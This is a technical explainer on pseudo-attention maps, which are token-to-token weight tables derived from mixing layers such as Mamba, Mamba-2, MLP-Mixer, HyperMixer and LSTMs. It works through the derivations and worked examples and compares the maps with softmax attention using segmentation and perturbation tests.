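# Pseudo-attention maps: reading attention-like weights out of layers that do not use attention

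## Attention weights and the layers that mix tokens without them

A pseudo-attention map is a table of numbers showing how strongly each position in a sequence affects every other position inside a neural network layer that does not use attention. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, computes a similar table as it runs, and researchers routinely plot it to see which words a model connects. Other kinds of layer move information between positions without computing such a table, so researchers derive one afterwards and often compare it with a transformer's to see whether the two layers do the same thing.

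### Tokens, channels and mixing

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An image model can similarly use square patches of a picture as tokens. The network represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and stacking these vectors gives a table with one row per token. Each column of the table is called a channel and contains one coordinate of every token's vector.

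A layer can work on this table in two directions. It can work along a row, changing one token's vector without using the others, or down the columns, passing information between positions. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) presents an image classifier that separates these operations completely, with one small network for rows and another for columns in every layer. The transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), has a similar division. Its feed-forward network processes each position separately and identically, so only the attention layer moves information between positions.

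*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applies the split within the attention layer. The table of attention weights determines which tokens information moves from and to, and the remaining matrices, which act on one vector at a time, determine what that information is. The table is worth having because it describes all the movement of information between positions within one attention head. Below, "mixing layer" means the part of a network layer that passes information between positions, whether or not it uses attention.

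### Softmax attention

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key gives a score for the pair. The layer divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key, and then applies the softmax function to each row: it exponentiates every score and divides by the sum of the exponentials in that row. The output at position *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values packed into matrices, the whole computation is

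$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Take the three tokens "the cat sat", and suppose that the scaled scores of "sat" against them are 1, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Language models of the usual kind also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity and its weight therefore to zero. With invented scores for the other two tokens as well, the full table might look like this:

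| Output at | the | cat | sat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| sat | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

A layer runs several such computations in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Each one is a head; the original transformer had eight per layer. A reader of these tables relies on four properties, often without noticing:

1. No entry is negative. A head can take more or less of a token's value vector, but it cannot subtract one.
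2. Each row sums to one. An entry is therefore a share of the output's weighted average, and it can rise only if another entry in the row falls.
3. There is one table per head, and the same weight applies to every coordinate of the value vector.
4. The layer uses the table. The output is the table times the values, so changing an entry changes what the layer passes on.

"True attention weights" will mean a table with all four. (Researchers dispute whether even these weights explain what a model predicts, a debate that bears on every comparison with them.)

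### Four other ways to mix tokens

The simplest replacement for attention is a network with fixed weights. MLP-Mixer runs each channel separately, as a list $x$ with one number per position, through a multilayer perceptron (MLP) made of two matrices with an elementwise nonlinearity $\sigma$ between them. Ignoring a normalisation step, the output is $x + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$. In the base-sized model of Tolstikhin and colleagues with 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives 196 tokens of 768 channels. The MLP maps the 196 numbers in each channel to 384 and back to 196, using the same two matrices for all 768 channels. These matrices are fixed after training and do not depend on the image. MLP-Mixer has none of the four properties, since its matrices also contain entries of either sign, their rows need not sum to one, and there are no heads. The layer also has no number for each pair of positions.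 The product $W_2W_1$ comes closest, but it would describe the layer only if $\sigma$ were the identity.

This design is poorly suited to text because sentences vary in length while the matrices have a fixed size, and what the network learns about a word at position 5 does not transfer to position 9. *HyperMixer* (Mai, Pannatier and colleagues, 2022) keeps the two-matrix network but generates its matrices from the tokens. A small auxiliary network takes the vector of token *j*, with information about its position added, and outputs row *j* of $W_1$; another produces the rows of $W_2$ in the same way. Each channel then goes through $W_2\,\sigma(W_1^T x)$. Row *j* of $W_1$ sets how strongly token *j* contributes to each hidden unit, and row *i* of $W_2$ sets how strongly each hidden unit contributes to output *i*. Without the nonlinearity, the weight from *j* to *i* would be the dot product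 of those two rows, which is close to a query times a key with no softmax. HyperMixer's mixing therefore depends on content, as attention's does, but it has none of the four properties. Mai and colleagues also note that the method does not yet work with causal masking, which rules it out for ordinary text generation.

Linear attention stays much nearer to the original. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponentiated score with a product $\phi(q_i)\phi(k_j)^T$, where $\phi$ is a simple function that makes every coordinate positive. With vectors written as rows, the output has two equal forms:

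$$y_i=\frac{\sum_j \left(\phi(q_i)\phi(k_j)^T\right)v_j}{\sum_j \phi(q_i)\phi(k_j)^T}=\frac{\phi(q_i)\left(\sum_j \phi(k_j)^T v_j\right)}{\phi(q_i)\sum_j \phi(k_j)^T}$$

The form on the left contains one table of weights per head, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The layer computes the form on the right, which adds up the products of keys and values once and reuses the sum for every query. The amount of computation therefore grows linearly with sequence length rather than quadratically. The layer doesn't use the table, but the table can be computed exactly from the queries and keys.

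*You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention* (Dborin, 2026) explains the later variants used in recent Qwen and Kimi models. Its derivation begins by dropping both the softmax and the denominator, which leaves a plain dot product. The weights can then be negative, and each row no longer sums to a fixed value. The derivation then turns to the DeltaNet family, where the layer keeps a running matrix that associates keys with values. When a token arrives, the layer reads out what the matrix already returns for that token's key and writes in only a fraction of the difference from the new value. The weight between two tokens therefore depends on the tokens around them as well as on one query and one key.

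A layer that goes through the sequence in order and carries forward a state of fixed size is a recurrent layer, and Katharopoulos and colleagues showed that linear attention with a causal mask is one. State space layers reach a similar design from control theory. For each channel separately they keep a state $h_t$ of a few numbers and update it at every token:

$$h_t=\bar{A}_t h_{t-1}+\bar{B}_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

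In earlier layers of this family, $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ were the same at every step, so how much of a token remained in the state depended only on how long ago it came. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made the update depend on the current token, mainly through a step size $\Delta$. A large $\Delta$ replaces the old state with the new token, while a $\Delta$ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. When the state is a single number, the update reduces to $h_t=(1-g_t)h_{t-1}+g_t x_t$, where $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and is computed from the current token. A filler such as "um" can get a $g_t$ near 0, so that it barely affects the state.

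A Mamba block also contains a short convolution and a gate, as Danielle and Paulo describe in a walk-through of the code on LessWrong. The convolution comes before the state space layer and replaces each channel's value with a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it, so neighbouring tokens are already mixed when the recurrence begins. After the state space layer, the gate multiplies the result, channel by channel, by another function of the block's input. The gate moves no information between positions, but it can shrink the result at each one.

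Mamba, too, has none of the four properties. The weights implicit in its recurrence can be positive or negative, and no softmax normalises them. Each channel has its own table of weights. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) contrast the 384 channels of a small vision Mamba with the three heads of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. The layer runs the recurrence without computing the tables.

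### Pseudo-attention maps

There are two basic ways to derive a token-by-token table from such layers. The first is to find, for a given input $x$, a matrix $A(x)$ that reproduces the layer's output, $y=A(x)x$, and read its entry in row *i* and column *j* as the weight of token *j* in output *i*. Ali and colleagues did this for Mamba's state space layer and called the result hidden attention. The second is to differentiate the layer, which measures how much output *i* changes when token *j* changes slightly. Mai and colleagues did this for HyperMixer and called the gradient "pseudo-attention". This report uses the term more broadly, for any token-by-token table derived from a layer that does not compute softmax attention weights.

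Mai and colleagues trained small models on a synthetic task, saw that HyperMixer's map resembled the one from attention, and concluded that HyperMixer learns an attention-like function. Ali and colleagues argued from the algebra that Mamba's layer is a variant of causal self-attention. Unlike the HyperMixer comparison, which rests on a pattern that appeared in training, this argument would hold just as well for a layer with random weights, so by itself it cannot show what a trained Mamba has learned.

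Softmax weights are never negative, so a weight of −0.9 has no counterpart in a softmax table. If two tokens have the same value in some channel, weights of 0.9 and −0.9 cancel exactly, but a plot of their absolute values shows two strong links even though the layer passed on nothing from those tokens in that channel. Lacking non-negative, normalised weights does not disqualify a map, though. Ali and colleagues point out that some attention models drop the softmax and perform about as well, which suggests that these properties are more a convenience for the reader than essential to attention. But a researcher then needs a further argument to conclude anything about the layer from a pseudo-attention map's resemblance to attention.

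### Why hybrid models raise the question

This matters in practice in 2026 because many language models combine attention layers with recurrent ones. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) presents five open models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. In each, 80% of the layers are recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and 20% are full attention. NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* describes a much larger hybrid, with 120 billion parameters, that combines Mamba and transformer layers. Some models instead use both mechanisms within each block. Every block of Falcon-H1-0.5B, one of the models in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), runs a Mamba-2 path and an attention path in parallel, so the attention weights cover only part of the block's mixing.

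The recurrent layers in a hybrid model probably do a different job from the attention layers. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) credits linear layers with knowledge-based skills and skills that need very little context, and finds that recalling something from more than a few hundred tokens back requires attention. If that division holds, maps of the recurrent layers should show mostly short-range links, and a map that appeared to show long-range recall would need checking. Recurrent layers can still contribute to recall without performing the lookup, since *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traces the queries behind retrieval in hybrids to the linear-attention layers. A plot of only the attention weights in such a model shows which tokens a head reads from, but not how the earlier layers formed the query.

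## Writing a layer as a matrix that weights its inputs

An operator map is a matrix $A(x)$ that reproduces a layer's output on one input. Within a single channel, where $x$ and $y$ are lists with one number per token, this means

$$y=A(x)\,x,\qquad y_i=\sum_j A(x)_{ij}\,x_j$$

*Differential Mamba* (Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani, 2025) traces the idea to the designers of the Hyena layer, who described self-attention as a "data-controlled linear operator", meaning that it multiplies the input by a matrix that itself depends on the input.

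If the layer is linear and its weights are fixed after training, the same matrix $A$ applies to every input, so a single plot of $A$ describes the model. If the matrix changes with the input, a plot shows the matrix for only one input, such as a sentence or picture, and another input may give a quite different matrix.

### Matrices that are the same for every input

The network gMLP, from *Pay Attention to MLPs* (2021), has one of the plainest mixing layers. It contains a learned matrix $W$ with one row and one column per position. In the notation of *VeloxNet* (2026), which uses the layer in a small image classifier, the layer splits the channels into two halves, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and computes

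$$Z_1\odot\left(W\,\text{LayerNorm}(Z_2)+b\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $b$ is a learned constant. Only $W$ moves information between positions, and it does not depend on the input. The factor $Z_1$ is a gate, so it can rescale row *i* of a channel's table but cannot change the proportions within the row.

*Synthesizer* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) introduces a fixed mixer that looks much more like attention. Its Random Synthesizer keeps a transformer's heads, values and softmax but replaces the query-key scores with a matrix $R$ of learned numbers, so each head computes $\text{softmax}(R)V$. The resulting weights have all four properties of true attention weights but are the same for every sentence.

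This did surprisingly little harm to English-to-German translation. The Random Synthesizer scored 27.27 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 27.67 for an ordinary transformer. With $R$ left at its random starting values, it still scored 23.89. Performance dropped more on other tasks. Perplexity in language modelling (lower is better) rose from 38.21 to 40.60, and a summarisation score fell from 35.77 to 33.10. A model can therefore perform well with a table of weights that looks like attention but does not come from comparing tokens.

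Tay and colleagues also tested an intermediate design, the Dense Synthesizer, in which a small network computes the whole of row *i* from token *i*'s vector. This table changes with the sentence, but the weight at row *i* and column *j* depends only on token *i* and the position *j*, not on the word at that position, even after the softmax. A layer's weights can therefore depend on its input without matching one token's content against another's.

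S4, the state space layer that *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) introduced, also has a constant matrix, since its $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$ do not change from step to step. On its way from position *j* to position *i*, a token's value is multiplied once by $\bar B$, then by $\bar A$ at each of the $i-j$ steps in between, and finally by $C$. With $\alpha$ for the operator map, to keep it apart from the state matrix $\bar A$,

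$$\alpha_{ij}=C\,\bar A^{\,i-j}\,\bar B\qquad (j\le i)$$

With a single-number state, $C=\bar B=1$ and $\bar A=0.5$, the matrix rows for any three tokens are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.25, 0.5, 1). *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) identifies these fixed weights as the difference between S4 and linear attention, since $\bar B$ and $C$ have roughly the roles of keys and queries but S4 does not compute them from the input.

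### The LSTM's memory as a weighted sum

Researchers had already found input-dependent weights inside a much older recurrent network. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and carries a memory vector $c_t$ from token to token:

$$c_t=i_t\odot\tilde c_t+f_t\odot c_{t-1}$$

Here $\tilde c_t$ is the new content, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory stays. Both gates take values between 0 and 1. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, substituted the formula into itself repeatedly and got

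$$c_t=\sum_{j\le t}\left(i_j\odot f_{j+1}\odot\cdots\odot f_t\right)\odot\tilde c_j$$

The weight on the content from step *j* is the fraction the input gate let in multiplied by the fraction each later forget gate kept.

This isn't yet an operator map on the tokens, because an ordinary LSTM computes $\tilde c_j$ from both token *j* and its own previous output, which already contains information about earlier tokens. A word with almost no weight of its own can therefore still affect the memory through the content of a later word. Levy and colleagues removed this route by making $\tilde c_j$ a linear function of token *j* alone. On a standard language modelling benchmark, this change slightly improved perplexity, from 83.9 to 80.5, whereas removing the gates instead raised it to 140.9. In English-German translation, simplifying the content lowered BLEU by 0.35, and removing the gates lowered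 it by nearly 12. The weighted sum therefore accounted for most of the LSTM's performance on these tasks, and in the simplified network each weight does apply to a function of a single token.

Levy and colleagues called the simplified cell a "cousin" of self-attention and plotted its weights as others plot attention. They noted three differences from self-attention. Each weight is a vector, with a separate number for every coordinate of the memory. Each new forget gate multiplies the weight on a token by a number below one, so the weight can only shrink as the sequence goes on, which favours nearby words. The weights also don't pass through a softmax, so they can add up to as much as the length of the sequence.

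Such a formula describes what a layer computes, but its weights depend on training. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives parameter settings under which a gated recurrent network reproduces linear self-attention exactly. After training, linear recurrent networks with multiplicative interactions effectively implemented this construction, but LSTMs and GRUs, a related design, did not.

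### Unrolling Mamba's recurrence

The same substitution works for Mamba, and there it gives an operator map on the layer's input directly. With the update $h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t$ and an empty starting state, the first three steps are

$$\begin{aligned}h_1&=\bar B_1x_1\\ h_2&=\bar A_2\bar B_1x_1+\bar B_2x_2\\ h_3&=\bar A_3\bar A_2\bar B_1x_1+\bar A_3\bar B_2x_2+\bar B_3x_3\end{aligned}$$

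Each token enters the state through its own $\bar B$, and every later step multiplies it by that step's $\bar A$. Multiplying the state at step *i* by $C_i$ gives the output, so the weight of token *j* in output *i* is

$$\alpha_{ij}=C_i\,\left(\bar A_i\,\bar A_{i-1}\cdots\bar A_{j+1}\right)\,\bar B_j\qquad (j\le i)$$

and zero for later tokens. On the diagonal the product is empty and the entry is $C_i\bar B_i$. This matrix is what Ali and colleagues named hidden attention. The derivation involves no approximation: multiplying $x$ by $\alpha$ gives the same numbers as running the recurrence.

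The three factors depend on different tokens. $\bar B_j$ comes from token *j* and, like a key, sets what that token writes into the state. $C_i$ comes from token *i* and, like a query, sets what output *i* takes from the state. The product in the middle, which has no counterpart in a query-key score, depends on every token after *j*, up to and including *i*, and usually makes the weight smaller as the distance between *j* and *i* grows.

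Mamba's step size $\Delta$ appears in both the key-like factor, $\bar B_j=\Delta_jB_j$, and the decay, $\bar A_k=\exp(\Delta_kA)$, where $A$ is a learned diagonal matrix with negative entries. The product of the $\bar A_k$ is $\exp\left(A\sum_k\Delta_k\right)$, so a large $\Delta$ replaces the old state with the new token. Mamba computes $\Delta$ by applying softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, to a linear function of the token. Ali and colleagues replace softplus with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to get a more readable approximation. If the linear function is negative for a token, that token then has $\Delta=0$, so its column in the map is zero and it causes no decay.

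All of these quantities depend on the token's full vector, although the matrix multiplies only one channel, so a change in channel 200 can change a weight in channel 7's matrix.

Ali and colleagues use a counting problem to show what the decay factor adds. Given a string of zeros and ones, the layer must output the length of the current run of ones, so that 1, 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 0, 1. One Mamba channel can do this if $\bar A_t$ equals $x_t$, because each zero then clears the state, and earlier tokens get no weight in the outputs from that point on. (This ignores the exponential, which keeps $\bar A$ above zero in a real Mamba.) They prove that one attention head cannot do the same for sequences of three or more tokens, but only for a head that represents each token by a single number and has no information about positions. We can therefore conclude little from the proof about a full-sized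 transformer, but the example does show a kind of dependence that comparing two tokens at a time doesn't capture.

A Mamba layer also contains many more of these tables than an attention layer. Since $\bar A$ is diagonal, the $N$ numbers in a channel's state never mix, and $\alpha$ is a sum of $N$ tables, one for each number. A Mamba layer with $D$ channels therefore has $DN$ tables, while an attention layer with $H$ heads has $H$. For the small vision models that Ali and colleagues compare, with 384 channels and three heads, the ratio is $128N$, which they round to about $100N$. With $N = 16$, the ratio would be 2,048.

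That figure is somewhat high, because the $N$ tables in a channel are summed before anything reaches the output. Counting one map per channel lowers the ratio to 128. The maps are also similar by construction because, as Ali and colleagues point out, only $A$ and $\Delta$ differ between channels, while all channels share the projections that produce $B$ and $C$. The formula covers only the state space layer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) extends it to most of the surrounding block, adding factors for the gate, the short convolution and normalisation.

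### A three-token example

Take one channel with a state of a single number, and suppose that for some input the layer has computed $\bar B=(1,2,-1)$, $C=(1,1,0.5)$, $\bar A_2=0.5$ and $\bar A_3=0.8$. The third row of the map is then

$$\begin{aligned}\alpha_{31}&=0.5\times0.8\times0.5\times1=0.2\\ \alpha_{32}&=0.5\times0.8\times2=0.8\\ \alpha_{33}&=0.5\times(-1)=-0.5\end{aligned}$$

and the full table is

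| Output at | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | Row sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| token 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| token 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the channel's values are $x=(3,1,2)$, the recurrence gives states of 3, 3.5 and 0.8 and a final output of $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. The third row of the matrix gives the same output, $0.6+0.8-1=0.4$.

The entries above the diagonal are zero, as in a causal attention table, but the other entries are multipliers that can be negative and need not sum to 1 across a row. The −0.5 means that the third output subtracts half of its own token's value. The 0.8 in the third row means that the layer multiplies token 2's value by 0.8. It is not a share of 80%, because the third row sums to 0.5 and the second to 2.5. Its importance depends on how large token 2's value is and on what the other terms add or cancel.

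Now suppose a different second token makes $\bar A_2$ equal to 0.1 and leaves everything else the same. The weight of token 1 in output 3 drops from 0.2 to 0.04, although tokens 1 and 3 haven't changed, while the weight of token 3 stays at −0.5. In softmax attention, changing token 2 would also affect the weight of token 1, through the denominator, but it would multiply the weights of tokens 1 and 3 by the same factor.

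The missing scale also causes practical problems. One transformer technique removes noise by subtracting one softmax table from another, both with entries between 0 and 1. When Schneider and colleagues adapted it to Mamba, they had to add a normalisation step because the outputs of two Mamba layers have no common scale.

### Mamba-2 as masked linear attention

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified the layer in a way that brings the map closer to attention. In their Mamba-2, the state matrix at each step is a single number $a_t$ between 0 and 1, applied to the whole state. The decay then moves out of the middle of the formula, and what remains is a dot product between $C_i$ and $B_j$. With the vectors $C_i$ and $B_j$ stacked as the rows of two matrices, the whole table is

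$$M=L\circ\left(CB^\top\right),\qquad L_{ij}=a_i a_{i-1}\cdots a_{j+1}\quad (j\le i)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $L$ is zero above the diagonal. $CB^\top$ takes the place of $QK^\top$, there is no softmax, and $L$ is a causal mask whose entries fade with distance at a rate that the input controls. If every $a_t$ is 1, the mask contains only ones and zeros, and $M$ is causal linear attention without its denominator.

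With a state size of one, the three-token example already has this form:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&2&0\\0.2&0.8&-0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.4&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1&2&-1\\1&2&-1\\0.5&1&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Mamba-2 also groups its channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels each, and every channel in a head uses the same matrix. Sharing a matrix restores one of the four properties of attention weights and leaves far fewer maps to examine.

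Mamba and Mamba-2 also share a constraint, because everything that later tokens receive from earlier ones passes through a state of $N$ numbers. Dao and Gu prove that this limits every block of the matrix on or below the diagonal to rank $N$, so its rows are all combinations of at most $N$ patterns. The example has $N=1$. In its first two columns, the third row, (0.2, 0.8), is 0.4 times the second, (0.5, 2). Outputs 2 and 3 can take different amounts of the first two tokens, but always in the same ratio of one to four. A softmax head has no such restriction. If each of 50 later tokens draws on a different one of 50 earlier tokens and on nothing else, the block between them has rank 50, and a layer with a smaller state cannot produce it exactly.

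Splitting the weight into its factors has proved useful. Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, wanted to discard about three quarters of the video tokens in a model that combines Mamba-2 and attention layers, so they needed to score each token's relevance to the user's question. The dot product of $B$ and $C$ alone worked better as a score than the size of the operator map's entry, which also includes the decay. When they pruned at the attention layers and at two Mamba layers between each pair of them, average accuracy on three long-video benchmarks fell from 61.97 to 53.88 with the full entry, but only to 61.47 with the dot product. The decay had pushed the weights of early frames towards zero in some layers, however relevant those frames were.

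The full entry still correctly measured how much each token contributed to that layer's output. But Jiang and colleagues wanted to know which tokens matched the question, and the exact operator map was unsuitable for that.

### An exact map for MLP-Mixer and HyperMixer

MLP-Mixer and HyperMixer have no recurrence to unroll, and the nonlinearity between their two matrices seems to rule out an operator map. It doesn't, because of the particular function that they use. GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, introduced, has a formula that the survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) gives as

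$$\text{GELU}(u)=u\,\Phi(u)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $u$. It rises from near 0 for very negative $u$, through 0.5 at zero, to near 1. GELU therefore multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the number itself.

In HyperMixer, each channel goes through $y=W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1^\top x)$. (Mai and colleagues also write this with the labels swapped, as $W_1\,\text{GELU}(W_2^\top x)$.) Replacing GELU by the multiplication gives

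$$y=\underbrace{W_2\;\text{diag}\left(\Phi(W_1^\top x)\right)W_1^\top}_{A(x)}\;x$$

where diag places the factors on the diagonal of a matrix that is otherwise zero. The bracketed matrix is an exact operator map for that channel. The same step works for MLP-Mixer, with $W_1$ in place of $W_1^\top$ and with its skip connection adding the identity matrix. This derivation is not Mai and colleagues' own, since the map that they drew is the gradient.

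The entry for tokens *i* and *j* is the dot product of row *i* of $W_2$ and row *j* of $W_1$, with each hidden unit's term multiplied by its factor $\Phi$. With ReLU instead of GELU, the factors would be exactly 0 or 1, and the map would be a sum over the active units.

A cruder map leaves out the factors and uses the product $W_2W_1^\top$, which has the advantage of being the same for every channel but can be badly wrong. Suppose there are two hidden units. Token *j* feeds them with weights 2 and −2, and both feed output *i* with weight 1. The product is $2-2=0$, which suggests no link. Let token *j* have the value 1 in some channel, and every other token 0. The two units receive 2 and −2, their factors are 0.977 and 0.023, and the exact entry is $2\times0.977-2\times0.023=1.91$. In a channel where token *j* has the value −1, the factors are swapped and the entry is −1.91. The output is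 1.91 in both channels. The crude map therefore misses a strong link, which the exact map shows with opposite signs in the two channels. Averaging the exact map over those two channels would also give zero.

MLP-Mixer's map changes with the input even though its two matrices are fixed, because the factors in the exact formula depend on the input. In HyperMixer, the matrices also depend on the input, since they are generated from the tokens. Mai and colleagues found it useful to tie HyperMixer's two matrices, setting $W_1=W_2$, which saves parameters. The map is then symmetric, meaning that token *j* has the same weight in output *i* as token *i* has in output *j*. An attention table doesn't have to be symmetric, and relations in language often aren't. For example, interpreting a pronoun depends on its noun far more than interpreting the noun depends on the pronoun.

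### Fixed, gated and input-controlled mixers

Ali and colleagues sort state space layers and their relatives by how the input enters the matrix. They first set aside elementwise operations, which act on each token separately and correspond to diagonal matrices. Whatever moves information between tokens is a mixer, and the mixers fall into three groups:

| Mixer | Form of the map | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
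| Fixed | $A$ | S4 and its variants DSS and S5 |
| Fixed, with a gate | $\text{diag}(g(x))\,A$ | GSS, Hyena |
| Input-controlled | $A(x)$ | Mamba's state space layer, softmax attention |

GSS adds a gate to DSS, and Hyena combines long convolutions with gates. By the same criterion, gMLP belongs in the second row and the Random Synthesizer in the first. Ali and colleagues hypothesize, but do not test, that the third kind of mixer is crucial for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They base this on earlier studies, which found that Mamba was the first state space model to match transformers at in-context learning.

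The table separates the second and third groups too sharply. With a state size of one, Dao and Gu's matrix is $\text{diag}(C)\,L\,\text{diag}(B)$, and if the decay is constant, $L$ is fixed. The layer is then a fixed mixer with a gate before and after it, but every entry $C_iL_{ij}B_j$ still depends on both tokens. A larger state replaces the product of two numbers with a dot product, so token *i* can give more weight to one earlier token than another, and token *i*+1 can do the reverse.

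HyperMixer belongs in the third group, but MLP-Mixer doesn't fit neatly into any of them. MLP-Mixer has the parameters of a fixed mixer, and its exact map varies with the input only through the factors $\Phi$. In the base-sized model, each channel's map is a sum of the same 384 tables, one per hidden unit, and the input only changes how much each table is scaled.

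## How much of the layer a map includes, and why more than one map fits

Hidden attention describes Mamba's state space layer exactly, but the short convolution before it and the gate after it also affect how much of one token reaches another. Because of the convolution, column 5 of the hidden attention matrix refers to a mixture of tokens 2 to 5, not just token 5.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes models that learned to recall the value that had followed a given key earlier in the sequence. Their convolution moved each key one position later, to the position of its value, and left the values in place. A map of the state space layer alone can show a link to that position, but not that the convolution moved the key there.

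### Adding the convolution, activation and gate

Wolf and colleagues write these other steps as matrices too. A Mamba block first applies a linear layer to each token's vector. The result goes through the convolution, then an activation function called SiLU, then the state space layer, while a second branch computes the gate. A final linear layer acts on the gated output. SiLU is similar to GELU. It multiplies a number $u$ by $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, which lies between 0 and 1.

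Let $x$ be one channel after the first linear layer. The convolution multiplies it by a matrix $M$, whose rows contain shifted copies of the filter. SiLU multiplies the result by a diagonal matrix $Z$ with the factors $\sigma$ on its diagonal. The state space layer multiplies by $\alpha$, the hidden attention matrix, and the gate by another diagonal matrix, $W'$. Together,

$$y=W'\,\alpha\,Z\,M\,x=Hx$$

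Only $M$ and $\alpha$ move information between positions. $Z$ rescales the columns of $\alpha$, and $W'$ rescales the rows of the finished map.

The third row of the three-token matrix from the previous section is (0.2, 0.8, −0.5). If the convolution adds half of the preceding token to each token, and we ignore the activation, token 1 reaches output 3 both directly and through token 2, so its weight rises to $0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.6$. The weight of token 2 falls to $0.8-0.5\times0.5=0.55$, and that of token 3 stays at −0.5. The largest weight in the row is now on token 1 instead of token 2. A gate of 0.1 at the third position would turn the row into (0.06, 0.055, −0.05), which keeps the order of the weights but reduces each token's contribution to a tenth.

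For Mamba-2, Wolf and colleagues add one more diagonal matrix to account for the normalisation after the gate. They derive similar maps for several other recurrent layers, including Griffin, RetNet and RWKV. RWKV comes closest to softmax attention because it divides exponentials by their sum, so the weights before its gate are non-negative and each row sums to one. Every channel still has its own table of weights, however.

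$H$ leaves out the block's first and last linear layers because they mix channels but not tokens. That is reasonable for studying which positions exchange information, but a channel of $H$ is then not a coordinate of the vectors that enter or leave the block, and the last linear layer can cancel or amplify what different channels carry. The formula also ignores biases. A bias in the convolution adds a constant that does not come from any token, so $Hx$ differs slightly from the real output in a block with such a bias.

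### Segmentation and perturbation tests

Wolf and colleagues compared $H$ with the earlier map mainly on a small vision Mamba that classifies ImageNet pictures. The model has an extra classification token, whose row in each map contains a score for every image patch. These scores form a heatmap.

They made heatmaps in three ways. The simplest uses the maps as they are. Attention rollout averages each layer's maps over channels, adds the identity matrix for the skip connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. The third, attribution, uses a method from Ali and colleagues that multiplies each layer's averaged map by a gradient for the class in question and keeps only the positive entries before multiplying across layers. A score in these tests therefore reflects many maps combined, and with attribution also a gradient, rather than one layer's matrix.

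The segmentation test compares the heatmap with a reference outline of the object in the picture. Its main measure, mIoU, is the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together, averaged over the test. The attribution heatmaps scored as follows (in percent, higher is better):

| Parts of the block in the map | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 79.60 | 62.51 |
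| All but the activation | 79.32 | 62.41 |
| All but the gate | 75.11 | 55.78 |
| State space layer only | 72.39 | 53.19 |
| All but the convolution | 70.01 | 50.64 |

The convolution and the gate both help, but a map that covers more of the block doesn't always score higher. The map without the convolution still contains the gate and the activation, yet it does worse than the map of the state space layer alone. Without the activation term $Z$, the matrix no longer reproduces the layer's output, but mIoU falls by only 0.1 points. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a map is exact.

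The method of combining the maps matters about as much as their content. The same $H$ scored 47.28 with the raw maps, 58.48 with rollout and 62.51 with attribution. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, scored 60.63 with its own version of attribution.

In the perturbation test, Wolf and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of a picture's pixels in the order given by the heatmap, and measured the area under the accuracy curve (AUC). A lower AUC is better when the most relevant pixels are masked first, because accuracy should fall early, and a higher AUC is better when the least relevant are masked first. With attribution, replacing the earlier map with $H$ lowered the AUC from 16.619 to 11.350 when the most relevant pixels were masked first, and raised it from 39.632 to 51.310 when the least relevant were masked first. The transformer's AUCs were 15.351 and 48.089, respectively.

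These are large improvements, and a better ranking has practical uses. The prompting technique AMPLIFY, for example, uses explanations from a smaller model to write better few-shot prompts. On a sarcasm benchmark, AMPLIFY raised the accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba from 44.54% to 53.11% with the earlier map and to 56.15% with $H$. On a common-sense benchmark with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the two maps performed equally well.

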